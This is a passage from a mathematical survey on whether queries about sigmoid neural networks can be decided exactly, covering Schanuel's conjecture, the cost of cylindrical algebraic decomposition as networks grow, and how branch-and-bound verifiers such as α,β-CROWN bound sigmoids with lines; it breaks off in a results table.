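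The proof depends on noticing a product and doesn't carry over to similar formulas. With 17 in place of 16, the property is false, because at x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 the output exceeds 1/2 by about 0.000124, while the new bound allows only 0.000118. A decision procedure has to handle both versions, as well as those with any other polynomial in place of this one. These formulas mix x₁, x₂, e^(x₁) and e^(x₂), and no known procedure decides all such formulas unconditionally.

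### Two equations and a third test

In most properties of this kind the decisive input lies inside the square, at a point with no simple description. Suppose the output may exceed a level c only by the squared distance from a reference input (1/4, 3/4):

M(x₁, x₂) ≤ c + (x₁ − 1/4)² + (x₂ − 3/4)².

This holds on the whole square exactly when c is at least H, the maximum of M minus the squared distance. The squared distance curves much more strongly than M, so there is only one maximum, and both partial derivatives are zero there:

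2(x₁ − 1/4) = σ′(x₁) − σ′(x₁ + x₂)
2(x₂ − 3/4) = σ′(x₂) − σ′(x₁ + x₂)

The solution (s₁, s₂) is about (0.2761, 0.7619), and H is about 0.51107. The property is therefore true for c = 0.512 and false for c = 0.511. To guarantee that it stops for every rational c, a program must test whether H − c is exactly zero at a point defined only by two equations.

With one exponential, the corresponding test had two equations for the two numbers t and e^t, so both had to be algebraic, which is impossible by Lindemann's theorem unless t is 0. Here there are four numbers, s₁, s₂, e^(s₁) and e^(s₂), and H = c would give only three equations for them. Elimination would leave a polynomial relation between, say, s₁ and e^(s₁), which would not contradict any known theorem.

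Lindemann's theorem would help if s₁ and s₂ were algebraic, but roots of such equations rarely are. For functions of one variable, Chonev and colleagues note that a sum of polynomials times exponentials with different algebraic exponents is zero at a nonzero algebraic number only if every polynomial is zero there.

It can be proved unconditionally that s₁/s₂ is irrational and that s₁ and s₂ are not both algebraic, but neither fact rules out H = c. If the ratio were rational, we could write s₁ = p·u and s₂ = q·u with whole numbers p and q, and each of the two equations would express u as a rational function of e^u. By the argument for one exponential, both equations could hold at the same nonzero u only if the two rational functions were identical. For large u they approach 1/(4p) and 3/(4q), so q would have to be 3p, but s₂/s₁ is about 2.76. If s₁ and s₂ were both algebraic, e^(s₁) and e^(s₂)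 would be algebraically independent by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which contradicts the first equation because it is an algebraic relation between them.

### Schanuel's conjecture for two numbers

For two real numbers, the conjecture is that if s₁ and s₂ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least two of s₁, s₂, e^(s₁) and e^(s₂) are algebraically independent. In the example, the two equations express s₁ and s₂ as rational functions of e^(s₁) and e^(s₂), so if the conjecture holds, e^(s₁) and e^(s₂) are algebraically independent. H is a nonconstant rational function of these two numbers, so it would be transcendental. It could then not equal any rational c, and every comparison of H with c would terminate.

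For other pairs of equations, a third expression may be exactly zero at the solution. If so, the conjecture implies that either the zero follows from the two equations by polynomial algebra or s₁/s₂ is rational. For any proposed ratio, the single-exponential procedure can confirm that the equations have a solution with that ratio. A program can therefore calculate digits of the third expression, test the algebra and try ratios in parallel. If the conjecture holds, one of these searches will succeed.

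Lindemann and Weierstrass proved Schanuel's conjecture for two algebraic numbers, but very little else has been proved. Applied to 1 and πi, the conjecture would imply that e and π are algebraically independent, yet even whether e + π is irrational is unknown (nLab, *Schanuel's conjecture*). According to Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought the conjecture very likely true and extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since.

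Two mixed quantities don't always require it. If a property is linear in the inputs and no exponential constants occur, the equations for the maximum contain only exponentials. At an isolated solution the exponentials are then algebraic, and s₁ and s₂ are logarithms of algebraic numbers. For example, the largest value of

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − 2x₁/9 − 3x₂/16

over nonnegative inputs is at x₁ = ln 2, x₂ = ln 3, where it equals 17/12 − (2/9)·ln 2 − (3/16)·ln 3, about 1.0566. Baker's theorem of 1966 implies that this number is irrational. The theorem states that if logarithms of algebraic numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then they and the number 1 remain linearly independent when the coefficients may be any algebraic numbers. Comparing the maximum with a rational threshold therefore always ends.

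Baker's theorem covers only linear combinations of logarithms. If the query fixes the same point through the outputs, with σ(x₁) = 2/3 and σ(x₂) = 3/4, and asks whether x₁·x₂ is at least c, the program has to compare c with the product ln 2·ln 3, about 0.7615. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, ln 2 and ln 3 are algebraically independent, so their product can't be rational. An upper limit on the inputs can cause trouble even for linear properties, because the maximum may lie on an edge such as x₁ = 1, where e appears in the formula as a constant.

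### The lower bound that Macintyre and Wilkie require

Macintyre and Wilkie's decision procedure needs something weaker than Schanuel's conjecture. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti restate this requirement as a computational task. Given exponential polynomials f₁, …, fₙ and g in n variables with integer coefficients, the task is to compute a positive integer T such that, at every non-singular solution of f₁ = … = fₙ = 0, either g = 0 or |g| > 1/T. A solution is non-singular if the matrix of partial derivatives of f₁, …, fₙ is invertible there, in which case Newton's method converges to it from any close enough starting point.

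In the example, n is 2, f₁ and f₂ are the two derivative equations with denominators cleared, and g is H − c, also with denominators cleared. Once T is known, approximating g accurately enough determines whether g is zero, as with the root barrier for a single constant.

Such a T always exists. By a theorem of Khovanskii, the system has only finitely many non-singular solutions, so the nonzero values of |g| at those solutions have a minimum. Computing T this way would require knowing which values are nonzero, which is the original problem. Number theory gives explicit bounds for polynomials in e^η with η algebraic, but no known theorem gives them in general for two mixed quantities.

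Karimov and colleagues use the numbers ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 to illustrate how this differs from the full conjecture. Schanuel's conjecture implies that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes at these numbers. Macintyre and Wilkie need only a computable limit on how small a nonzero value of such a polynomial can be, and their procedure would still work if some polynomial did vanish.

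The procedure proves a true "there is" sentence by searching for a certificate. It first combines all the conditions into one equation F = 0. To do this, it replaces each strict inequality G < 0 with G + e^v = 0, where v is a new variable, and merges several equations into one by adding their squares. If F has a root, it has one that is also a non-singular solution of some system of n equations. The procedure goes through all such systems, together with rational approximations to their solutions, until it finds a solution at which it can prove F = 0.

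The bound at the start of this section shows why the extra system is necessary. Suppose the query is whether M ever reaches 1/2 + x₁·x₂·(x₁ + x₂)/16 on the square. It does, along two whole edges, so Newton's method has no isolated root to converge to. The system x₁ = 0, 2x₂ − 1 = 0 has the single solution (0, 1/2), where substitution confirms the equality.

### What makes a quantity mixed

In a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons, the exponents contain at most min(n, k) linearly independent weighted sums. We can take these sums as variables and eliminate the remaining inputs, which occur only in polynomials. A network with hundreds of inputs and two hidden neurons therefore has at most two mixed quantities. If the two weighted sums are independent, we can include the biases in the variables, as with a single neuron.

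If the property concerns only the outputs and linear inequalities limit the inputs, the number of mixed quantities is zero. Three common features of queries raise it:

- A property can compare outputs with inputs. Isac and colleagues allow this in their definition of verification, where the property P(x, y) may involve the inputs x as well as the outputs y.
- A skip connection can carry inputs past the sigmoid layer and add them to a later layer. The output then contains the inputs outside the exponentials, even if the property mentions only the output.
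- The query can limit the Euclidean distance from a data point. With two hidden neurons and independent weighted sums t₁ and t₂, the possible pairs (t₁, t₂) fill an ellipse. The quadratic inequality for the ellipse contains t₁ and t₂ themselves, so both become mixed.

Exponential constants add the number 1 to the list of exponents. For M ≥ x₁/2 on the unit square, the only mixed quantity is x₁, because x₂ occurs only in b = e^(x₂). But the upper limit on b is e, so the termination proof needs Schanuel's conjecture for the pair (1, x₁), as it does for one-input networks with different biases. If x₂ had no upper limit, the constant e would disappear and Lindemann's theorem would be enough.

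### A second hidden layer

With a second hidden layer, mixed quantities appear even when the property concerns only the output. Consider a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each and no biases:

y(x) = σ(σ(2x)) − σ(σ(x)).

Let z = e^x. The first-layer outputs are then h₁ = z/(1 + z) and h₂ = z²/(1 + z²), and the second layer contains e^(h₁) and e^(h₂). This substitution eliminates x, but h₁ and h₂ are now mixed, because they appear both in polynomial equations with z and as exponents.

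For x ≥ 0 the output has a maximum of about 0.03195 near x = 1.008, so it can reach 0.0319 but not 0.032. The derivative is zero at the maximum, which gives a polynomial equation in z, e^(h₁) and e^(h₂). If the maximum were exactly a rational number c, there would be a second equation, and no two of these three numbers would be algebraically independent. Schanuel's conjecture for h₁ and h₂ excludes this, since it requires two algebraically independent numbers among h₁, h₂, e^(h₁) and e^(h₂). The conjecture applies because h₁/h₂ is irrational. A rational ratio would make z algebraic, and the derivative equation would then contradict Lindemann's theorem.

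If the first hidden layer has only one neuron, every exponent in the second layer is a rational multiple of that neuron's output h₁ plus a bias. All the exponentials are then powers of one exponential, multiplied by constants, and h₁ is the only mixed quantity. If the second layer has only one neuron, the only mixed quantity is the weighted sum u that this neuron receives, since elimination removes the variables of the first layer. In both cases, the query is in the single-exponential fragment and decidable unconditionally unless it contains exponential constants. If it does, the proof needs the conjecture for 1 and the mixed quantity, as it did for σ(σ(1)), the value at input 1 of a network with one neuron in each layer.

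The same reasoning gives a limit for deeper networks. If the hidden layers have widths k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, an output-only query with linear limits on the inputs has at most

min(k₁, k₂) + min(k₂, k₃) + …

mixed quantities, however many inputs there are. A property that involves all n inputs adds at most min(n, k₁). For a network with two inputs the limits are as follows.

| Widths of the hidden sigmoid layers | Property of the output only | Property that also involves both inputs |
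|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 6 |

Exponential constants add one more number to which the conjecture has to apply, while ReLU layers add none. Some choices of weights lower the count. For example, if the two first-layer neurons are σ(x) and σ(−x), their outputs sum to 1, so a network with widths 2, 2 has only one mixed quantity.

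Hidden relations of this sort matter even at a single known input. For example, a query might ask whether the network σ(σ(x) + σ(−x)) outputs σ(1) at x = 1. The exponents in the formula are 1, −1 and σ(1) + σ(−1). The zero test that Karimov and colleagues describe runs two searches at once. One computes digits, which eventually proves that the two values differ if they do. The other looks for whole-number relations among the exponents and proves them symbolically. Here it finds that the third exponent equals the first and replaces e^(σ(1)+σ(−1)) by e, which makes both sides identical. If the exponents have no such relation, Schanuel's conjecture implies that the difference is zero only if simplifying the formula makes it zero. The conjecture thus guarantees that one search succeeds, but the correctness of any answer the test gives does not depend on it.

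### A sigmoid on the output neuron

A sigmoid on the output neuron acts as a second hidden layer of width one. If the cutoff c is not 1/2, the formula contains ln(c/(1 − c)) as well as powers of e, as it does on a slice.

Suppose the query is whether σ(M) can reach 0.64 on the unit square. M is largest at (1, 1), so the program has to compare

2e/(e + 1) − e²/(e² + 1), about 0.5813, with ln(16/9), about 0.5754.

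A few digits are enough to show that the answer is "yes". A guarantee for every rational cutoff c again depends on Schanuel's conjecture for 1 and ln(c/(1 − c)).

Anyone free to choose the cutoff can avoid the problem by setting it on the weighted sum instead of the probability. The condition M ≥ 0.575, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6399, contains no logarithm, so the query is decidable unconditionally.

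### Unproved termination and undecidability

A class of queries is undecidable if no program can answer all of them correctly. Nobody has proved that the queries about sigmoid networks are undecidable. Such a proof would refute Schanuel's conjecture, which implies that all these queries are decidable.

The usual way to prove that a theory of the real numbers is undecidable is to define the integers in it. The sine function makes this possible, because x is an integer exactly when sin(xw) = 0 for every w with sin(w) = 0. A procedure that decided formulas with sine could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution, which is impossible. Wilkie's finiteness theorem rules out such a definition with the exponential function, but small additions can still lead to undecidability. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti cite a result of Hieronymi which implies that the theory of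 the real numbers becomes undecidable if formulas can refer to both the set of integer powers of 2 and the set of integer powers of 3.

Interval bounds and tests at rational points can settle most individual queries without the conjecture or an exact procedure. Suppose a query asks whether g(x) ≥ 0 for some x in a closed, bounded box, where g is the network's output minus the threshold. If the maximum of g is negative, splitting the box into smaller ones and bounding g on each by intervals eventually proves the answer is "no". If the maximum is positive, testing more and more rational points eventually finds one where g is positive. Both searches can run forever only if the maximum is exactly zero.

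Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, make this precise for a larger class of formulas. They call a sentence robust if small enough changes to its functions leave its truth value unchanged. "There is an x between −1 and 1 with sin x = 0" is robust because the sine crosses zero. "There is an x between 1 and 2 with sin x = 1" is true but not robust, because the sine only touches 1. Their algorithm never gives a wrong answer and always stops on robust sentences, but it may run forever on others. It requires bounded variables and restricts how equations may occur. A network query meets these conditions if its property consists of inequalities and we write the network as one expression instead of a list of equations.

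For the squared-distance property, this kind of refinement settles both c = 0.512 and c = 0.511, since neither equals H. It can't prove M ≤ 1/2 + x₁·x₂·(x₁ + x₂)/16, because every small box that touches one of the two edges contains points of equality. The edges require an exact argument, such as the one using tanh(u) ≤ u.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, give procedures that always terminate but return a weaker answer. For a tolerance δ > 0, the answer is either that a query is false or that it becomes true when its conditions are relaxed by δ. Ivanov and colleagues point out that this approach can handle sigmoid networks of any depth. However, if the query is whether any input violates the tight bound on M, both answers are allowed for every δ, because no input violates the bound but an arbitrarily small relaxation produces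 a violation along the two edges. The answer that the relaxed query is true therefore does not settle whether the bound holds.

The following table gives the status of each class of query when the weights, biases and thresholds are rational. For the classes listed as conditional, no unconditional procedure is known for the whole class, and the published general theorem is Macintyre and Wilkie's.

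| Class of query | What remains in the formula | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid neuron, any polynomial property | One mixed quantity | Unconditional | Derived from the theorem of Achatz and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, property of the outputs only, linear limits on the inputs | Exponential constants | Unconditional | Derived; Ivanov and colleagues published a version with a side condition |
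| One input, one hidden layer, output compared with the input, no biases or biases that a shift removes | One mixed quantity | Unconditional | Derived from the theorem of Achatz and colleagues |
| The same with other biases | One mixed quantity and exponential constants | Conditional | Published general theorem |
| One hidden layer, with a property or skip connection that involves several inputs | Usually two or more mixed quantities | Conditional | Published general theorem |
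| One hidden layer of at least two neurons, several inputs, limit on the Euclidean distance | Usually two or more mixed quantities | Conditional | Published general theorem |
| One hidden layer and a sigmoid output, cutoff 1/2 | Exponential constants | Unconditional | Derived |
| The same with another rational cutoff | Exponential constants and a logarithm | Conditional; unconditional without exponential constants | Published general theorem; exception derived |
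| Two hidden layers, one of them a single neuron, property of the outputs only | One mixed quantity, usually with exponential constants | Conditional; unconditional without exponential constants | Published general theorem; exception derived |
| Two hidden layers of at least two neurons each | Usually two or more mixed quantities | Conditional | Published general theorem |
| Any of these on a closed, bounded box, if the property consists of inequalities and the answer is robust | Any number of mixed quantities | Interval refinement stops with the right answer | Franek and colleagues |

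## What exact decision costs as networks grow

A procedure that always stops can still take too long to be practical. For a network with one hidden sigmoid layer, the running time depends most on how many inputs can vary, and less on the number of neurons and the number of digits in the weights.

### From weights to degrees

If three sigmoid neurons read one input x with weights 0.37, −1.42 and 2.05, the weights' common denominator is 100, so the exponential substitution sets z = e^(x/100). Apart from constants from the biases, the three exponentials become z^37, z^(−142) and z^205. Clearing the denominators gives a polynomial in z of degree 37 + 142 + 205 = 384, which a computer can handle easily. In general, the degree is the common denominator times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so each extra decimal place multiplies it by about ten.

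Trained networks rarely have weights with only two decimals. Rounded to 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, the three weights become 3,103,785, −11,911,823 and 17,196,646, each divided by 2^23. The degree is then 32,212,254. Small weights raise the degree further, because floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero. A fourth neuron with the weight 0.001 would raise the common denominator to 2^33 and the degree to about 33 billion.

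Shorter number formats lower the degree. In 16-bit floating point, the three original weights give degree 3,933. Some networks store each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 times a scale s that all the weights share. The three whole numbers are then 23, −88 and 127, and with z = e^(s·x) the degree is 238. In this format each neuron adds at most 127 to the degree, whatever the scale.

### High degree but few terms

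These polynomials are smaller than one would expect from their degree. Clearing the denominators gives at most one term for each subset of the neurons, as in the count of threshold crossings. The coefficient of each term is the sum of the output weights in its subset, minus the threshold, apart from constants that come from the biases. For 2σ(x) − σ(2x) and the threshold 1/2, the four coefficients are −1/2, 3/2, −3/2 and 1/2.

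Three neurons give a polynomial with at most eight terms, whether its degree is 384 or 32 million. The method that limits the number of threshold crossings alternately divides and differentiates, removing one term per round, so it needs at most seven rounds to reach a single term. The program can evaluate each term as an exponential of x, so it never needs to write out a power in the millions.

Exact equality tests are harder to keep small. To confirm that two polynomials share a root, a program can look for a common factor, and the division this requires can add many terms. For example, z^1000 − 1 has two terms, but dividing it by z − 1 gives a polynomial with 1,000. The program can instead calculate the roots to enough digits to tell whether they are equal. Mahler's bound on the distance between roots gives a number of digits that always suffices. For a polynomial with eight whole-number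 coefficients no larger than 4, it is about 900 decimal places at degree 384 and about 155 million at degree 32,212,254. Most queries need only a few digits, but the worst case matters when the output touches the threshold or comes extremely close to it.

The number of terms can double with each neuron, reaching 1,024 for 10 neurons, 1,048,576 for 20 and more than a billion for 30. If the biases are zero, terms with the same power of z merge, so the number of terms is at most the degree plus one. For example, 20 neurons without biases, whose weights have two decimals and an average absolute value of 1, give a polynomial of degree 2,000 with at most 2,001 terms. With nonzero biases, each coefficient is a sum of different powers of ε, and an exact program has to store all of those powers.

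### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights lowers the degree, but the program then verifies a different network. Rounding to two decimals changes each weight by at most 0.005. If x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output changes by at most a quarter of that, or 0.00125. For 20 neurons with output weights of 1 or −1, the total change is at most 0.025, so a proof about the rounded network needs a safety margin above 0.025 to carry over to the original.

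Without a margin, rounding can make a false property true. The network 2σ(x) − σ(2.01x) outputs 1/2 at x = 0, then dips to about 0.00013 below 1/2 near x = 0.08. The property "the output is at least 1/2 for x between 0 and 1" is therefore false. Rounding 2.01 to one decimal gives the running example 2σ(x) − σ(2x), for which the property is true and tight. A program that rounded first would approve a network that violates the requirement. The proof for the rounded network does show that the original network's output is at least 0.4975 on this interval, since this rounding changes the output by at most 0.0025 there.

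Anyone who can round the weights before deploying the network avoids the problem, because the rounded network is then the one in use. Rounding may make the network slightly less accurate, but one can measure the loss by testing.

### The published bound at degree 384

When a query compares the output with x and the biases add no complications, the formula contains t = x/100 and e^t, so the step bound of Barbagallo and colleagues applies. For a single function of degree 384, the bound's main factor is 385^13, or about 4·10^33. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 10^17 years, even if an oracle supplied signs instantly. Without the oracle, the bound would have about nine quadrillion digits, even if the constant hidden in its exponent were 1 and no coefficient were larger than 1.

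These figures do not predict running time. Of the 13 in the exponent, 4 comes from a general limit on the number of roots and 9 from the computation each Tarski query requires. At degree 384, that limit allows more than 170 billion roots, but for three neurons the equation N(x) = x has at most 15.

The bound also has to cover polynomials with high powers of both t and e^t, whereas a query such as N(x) ≤ x contains only the first power of t. This affects the degree of the polynomial that results when the procedure eliminates e^t from two polynomials. According to the formula that Barbagallo and colleagues use, the result can have degree 2·384² = 294,912 in t if both polynomials have degree 384 in t and in e^t, but at most 768 if both have degree 1 in t and 384 in e^t.

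An output-only query takes even less computation. If it contains no exponential constants, it concerns an ordinary polynomial in z. Barbagallo and colleagues cite a method that takes on the order of d²·log³ d steps to find the signs of such polynomials at each other's roots. For d = 384 this is about 30 million steps, which take less than a second if the numbers stay short.

### Several inputs

With two or more inputs, the substitution leaves a polynomial in several variables. Software usually eliminates these variables by cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which replaces the infinite set of inputs with a finite set of sample points. A small example is checking whether M(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) is at least 1/2 on the unit square. With a = e^(x₁) and b = e^(x₂), this is equivalent to checking whether (ab − 1)(a − 1)(b − 1) is nonnegative for a and b between 1 and e.

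- Projection finds the values of a at which the arrangement of the roots in b can change. The factor ab − 1 has the root b = 1/a, which meets the limit b = 1 at a = 1 and the limit b = e at a = 1/e. The factor a − 1 also gives a = 1, and the limits on a add 1 and e.
- Between 1 and e the arrangement never changes, so the samples a = 1, a = 2 and a = e are enough.
- Lifting repeats the process for b at each sample. The roots and limits again leave b = 1, b = 2 and b = e.

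The product is zero at five of the nine sample points and positive at the other four, so the property holds on the whole square.

Projection is the expensive step. It combines polynomials in pairs, and each combination can have a much higher degree than the polynomials it came from. If two polynomials have degree d in every variable, eliminating one variable can give a polynomial of degree 2d² in the others. The next elimination starts from 2d² and can reach 8d⁴. With n inputs, the last polynomial, which has only one variable left, can have degree

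(2d)^(2^(n−1)) / 2.

The exponent doubles with each additional input. Chen and Moreno Maza (2015), in *Quantifier Elimination by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition Based on Regular Chains*, say it is well known that the worst-case running time of quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The table shows the formula's values for two, three and five inputs.

| Degree in each input at the start | Two inputs | Three inputs | Five inputs |
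|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 128 | about 2 billion |
| 20 | 800 | 1,280,000 | about 2·10^25 |
| 384 | 294,912 | about 1.7·10^11 | about 7·10^45 |

These are upper limits. The polynomial for M has degree 2 in each variable, but its projections in the example had degree 1. Exponential constants can increase the degrees further, because a program that treats ε as another variable needs another round of elimination, which raises a limit of 128 to 32,768. Exact arithmetic that treats ε as a number avoids this round.

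The entry for two inputs and degree 384 is close to the limit of what a computer can do. Barbagallo and colleagues do this kind of elimination by interpolation, which here means computing a 768 × 768 determinant at each of 294,913 points. Ordinary Gaussian elimination would need about 4·10^13 arithmetic operations. At a billion operations per second, that would take about half a day with short numbers, but exact elimination takes longer because it produces coefficients with a great many digits. With three inputs, the last polynomial alone could have more than a hundred billion coefficients.

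A network with many inputs but few hidden neurons is easier than the table suggests, because the weighted sums can replace the inputs as variables. Suppose a network has 784 pixels as inputs and two hidden neurons, whose weighted sums, including biases, are t₁ and t₂. If a = e^(t₁) and b = e^(t₂), the condition on the output has degree 1 in both a and b. However, the limits on the pixels become more complex. A box of images corresponds to a polygon of possible pairs (t₁, t₂) with up to 1,568 sides. A pixel with the weights 0.37 and −1.42, for instance, contributes two sides of the form 1.42·t₁ + 0.37·t₂ = r, which becomes a^142·b^37 = e^(100r). A standard projection would combine every pair of the 1,568 sides, which is more than 1.2 million pairs.

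The results of Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti imply that network queries don't require doubly exponential time. But the complete solvers in REDLOG, Mathematica and Maple rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential, and on its variants. De Moura and Passmore noted that many of the theoretically faster methods for formulas with restricted quantifiers remained unimplemented, partly because no software could do the arithmetic they require.

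### Programs and measured times

REDLOG's implementation of the procedure by Achatz and colleagues covers only the exponential function, not the others to which McCallum and Weispfenning extended the method. *Isolating Bounded and Unbounded Real Roots of a Mixed Trigonometric-Polynomial* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) says the procedure's root-finding step is believed to be faster than an earlier algorithm, but gives no times for it.

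Xu, Li and Yang adapted that root-finding step in *Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* (2015). Their procedure follows the CAD scheme and can return a condition on the remaining variables as well as a yes or no answer. It uses systems of equations to represent sample points that have no algebraic description. Barbagallo and colleagues observe that nobody has analysed its theoretical running time either, and that doing so seems difficult.

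Adam Strzeboński published a root-finding procedure for a much larger class, which contains every function of one variable built from constants, exponentials, logarithms and inverse tangents by arithmetic and composition. This includes slices of sigmoid networks of any depth. The proof that the procedure stops relies on Schanuel's conjecture, and Chen and Ge note that the implementation replaces the exact zero test with a heuristic. A heuristic can mistake a very small number for zero, so it gives the least assurance for tight properties, which are the main reason to use an exact method. Chen and Ge add that very large or very small numbers can make the required precision infeasible.

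Mathematica's own documentation shows how much exponential constants can cost. Wolfram's *CylindricalDecomposition* describes the command for CAD, which requires exact input and accepts transcendental coefficients. One example has only two inequalities, of degrees 2 and 3, in three variables:

e·x² + π·y² + e^77·z² ≤ π^33  and  x³ − 9y³ + 7z³ ≥ 1.

Wolfram runs the example in its documentation with a 60-second limit and notes that it takes a long time because the coefficients have high degrees. Using 1,000-digit approximations gives an answer, but Wolfram warns that it may be incorrect. Powers like e^77 are common in network queries. If the biases have two decimal places, ε is e^(1/100), and a bias of 0.77 contributes ε^77.

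De Moura and Passmore timed their library, a module of the theorem prover Z3. In one test, the task was to take a root x of a polynomial of degree 15 and then find the roots of y³ + x³ + 1. The library took 0.05 seconds on a laptop processor, while an existing solver in Z3 had not finished after 30 minutes. In another test, the library took 0.28 seconds to build a number system from π, e, an infinitely small quantity and the roots of five polynomials, each with coefficients that could involve the earlier roots.

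Much of this speed comes from the library representing numbers without fractions as far as possible, because simplifying fractions requires repeated searches for common factors. Without this feature, the fourth of the five polynomials took 31 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after 30 minutes.

Calcium, a C library by Johansson (2020), also calculates exactly with algebraic and transcendental numbers. It searches for algebraic relations among the numbers and certifies them, so it could detect relations such as e = (e^(1/2))², which de Moura and Passmore's library leaves to the user.

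### An estimate of feasible sizes

None of these examples is a neural network, so the number of neurons exact methods can handle can only be estimated. The estimates below are for output-only queries about networks with one hidden layer. They are based on the sizes of the polynomials and assume a careful implementation and a few hours on one computer.

| Variables after simplification | Weights | Estimated number of neurons | Size that sets the limit |
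|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32-bit floating point | 10 to 15 | 32,768 terms for 15 neurons |
| One | Two decimals, zero biases | About 50 | Degree about 5,000 |
| Two | 1 or 2 in absolute value | About 5 | Degree up to 200 after one elimination |
| Three | 0, 1 or −1 | About 3 | Degree up to 648 after two eliminations |
| Five | Any | Special cases only | Degree up to 2 billion, even from degree 2 |

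For a slice with 32-bit weights, the chain of derivatives takes the most computation. It has about 500 million coefficients with 15 neurons and about 550 billion with 20. The estimate for weights with two decimals assumes that the weights have an average size of 1. At degree 5,000, the formula d²·log³ d gives about 15 billion steps, many of them on long numbers.

Better software could shift these figures, as de Moura and Passmore's measurements suggest, but some rows would shift more than others. The chain of derivatives takes about four times as much computation with each added neuron, so a program a thousand times faster could handle about five more neurons on a slice. With five inputs, the final degree grows as the 16th power of the starting degree, and the computation needed to find the roots grows roughly as the square of the final degree. The same speedup would therefore allow the starting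 degree to rise by only about a quarter.

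## What numerical verifiers reach and what they leave undecided

Numerical verifiers handle networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons by using conservative approximations. They replace each sigmoid with a straight line above it and another below it, calculate bounds on the output from these lines, and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) describes how α,β-CROWN does this for sigmoid, tanh and other curved functions. α,β-CROWN is an open-source verifier that won the annual VNN-COMP competition in 2025 and 2026.

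### Replacing a sigmoid by two lines

The sigmoid bends downwards to the right of 0, so a tangent there lies above the curve and a chord between two points there lies below it. The reverse holds to the left of 0. On an interval that contains 0, a verifier can bound the curve with a line that passes through one end of it and is tangent to it on the other side of 0.

The network from the first section computes y = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The query is whether y can reach 1/2. It cannot, because its maximum is about 0.462. The weighted sum t₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and t₂ = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The best upper bound on y from these intervals alone is σ(2) − σ(−1), about 0.612, which is too high to settle the query. The bound is loose because it combines t₁ = 2 with t₂ = −1, but t₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, which makes t₂ equal to 0.

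Lines preserve the connection between the two sums. On the given intervals,

σ(t₁) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197·t₁  and  σ(t₂) ≥ 0.495 + 0.236·t₂.

The first line is the tangent at t₁ = 1. The second meets the curve at t₂ = 1 and touches it near t₂ = −0.49. Both are rounded in the direction that keeps the inequalities true. Subtracting the second from the first and putting the inputs back gives

y ≤ 0.040 − 0.039·x₁ + 0.433·x₂,

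which is at most 0.473 on the square. No input reaches 1/2, and the proof took a few additions.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. For an upper bound, it replaces each value with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each value with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. If the bound is then c + A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ, and each input can move by at most ε from a centre, the bound's largest value is its value at the centre plus ε·(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|).

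To draw the lines, the verifier needs an interval for each neuron's weighted sum. It finds one by treating that neuron as the output and running the same calculation on the layers before it. Looser intervals in one layer lead to looser lines in the next, so the bounds get worse with depth. α,β-CROWN counteracts this by adjusting the lines, for example by moving the tangent points, to make the final bound as tight as it can.

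None of these steps depends on the denominators of the weights. A weight with 24 binary digits takes no more computation than a weight of 1, but in the exact procedures such a weight can raise the degree of a polynomial into the millions.

### Splitting the problem

If the threshold is 0.47 instead of 0.5, the property is still true, but the bound of 0.473 no longer proves it. The verifier can split the interval for t₂ at 0 and treat the two halves separately.

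- For t₂ ≤ 0, the tangent at −1 gives σ(t₂) ≥ 0.4655 + 0.197·t₂, so y ≤ 0.0695 + 0.394·x₂, which is at most 0.4635.
- For t₂ ≥ 0, the chord gives σ(t₂) ≥ 0.5 + 0.231·t₂, so y ≤ 0.035 − 0.034·x₁ + 0.428·x₂, which is at most 0.463.

Both bounds are below 0.47, so the property holds. Branch-and-bound repeats this on every part that remains open. It stops with a proof when no part is left, or without an answer when time runs out. A separate search follows the gradient of the output to look for counterexamples.

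Shi and colleagues call their version GenBaB. The only sensible place to split a ReLU neuron is 0, because the function is straight on either side. A sigmoid stays curved wherever it is split, so the choice of point matters. Before handling any queries, GenBaB takes each interval on a fine grid, finds the split point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines, and stores the result in a lookup table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 for a tanh network, and each network needs only one.

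The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split. Recalculating the final bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it from linear bounds stored during the first pass. On one network with four layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, a simpler branch-and-bound method proved 34 of 100 difficult queries. GenBaB's estimate raised this to 57, and adding the table of splitting points raised it to 58.

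### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. The table gives results for the first 100 test images. The third column counts the images for which a gradient attack found no counterexample, and the last column counts those that GenBaB left undecided.

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Largest change to a pixel | Not ruled out by an attack | Proved | Undecided |
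|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 93 | 71 | 22 |
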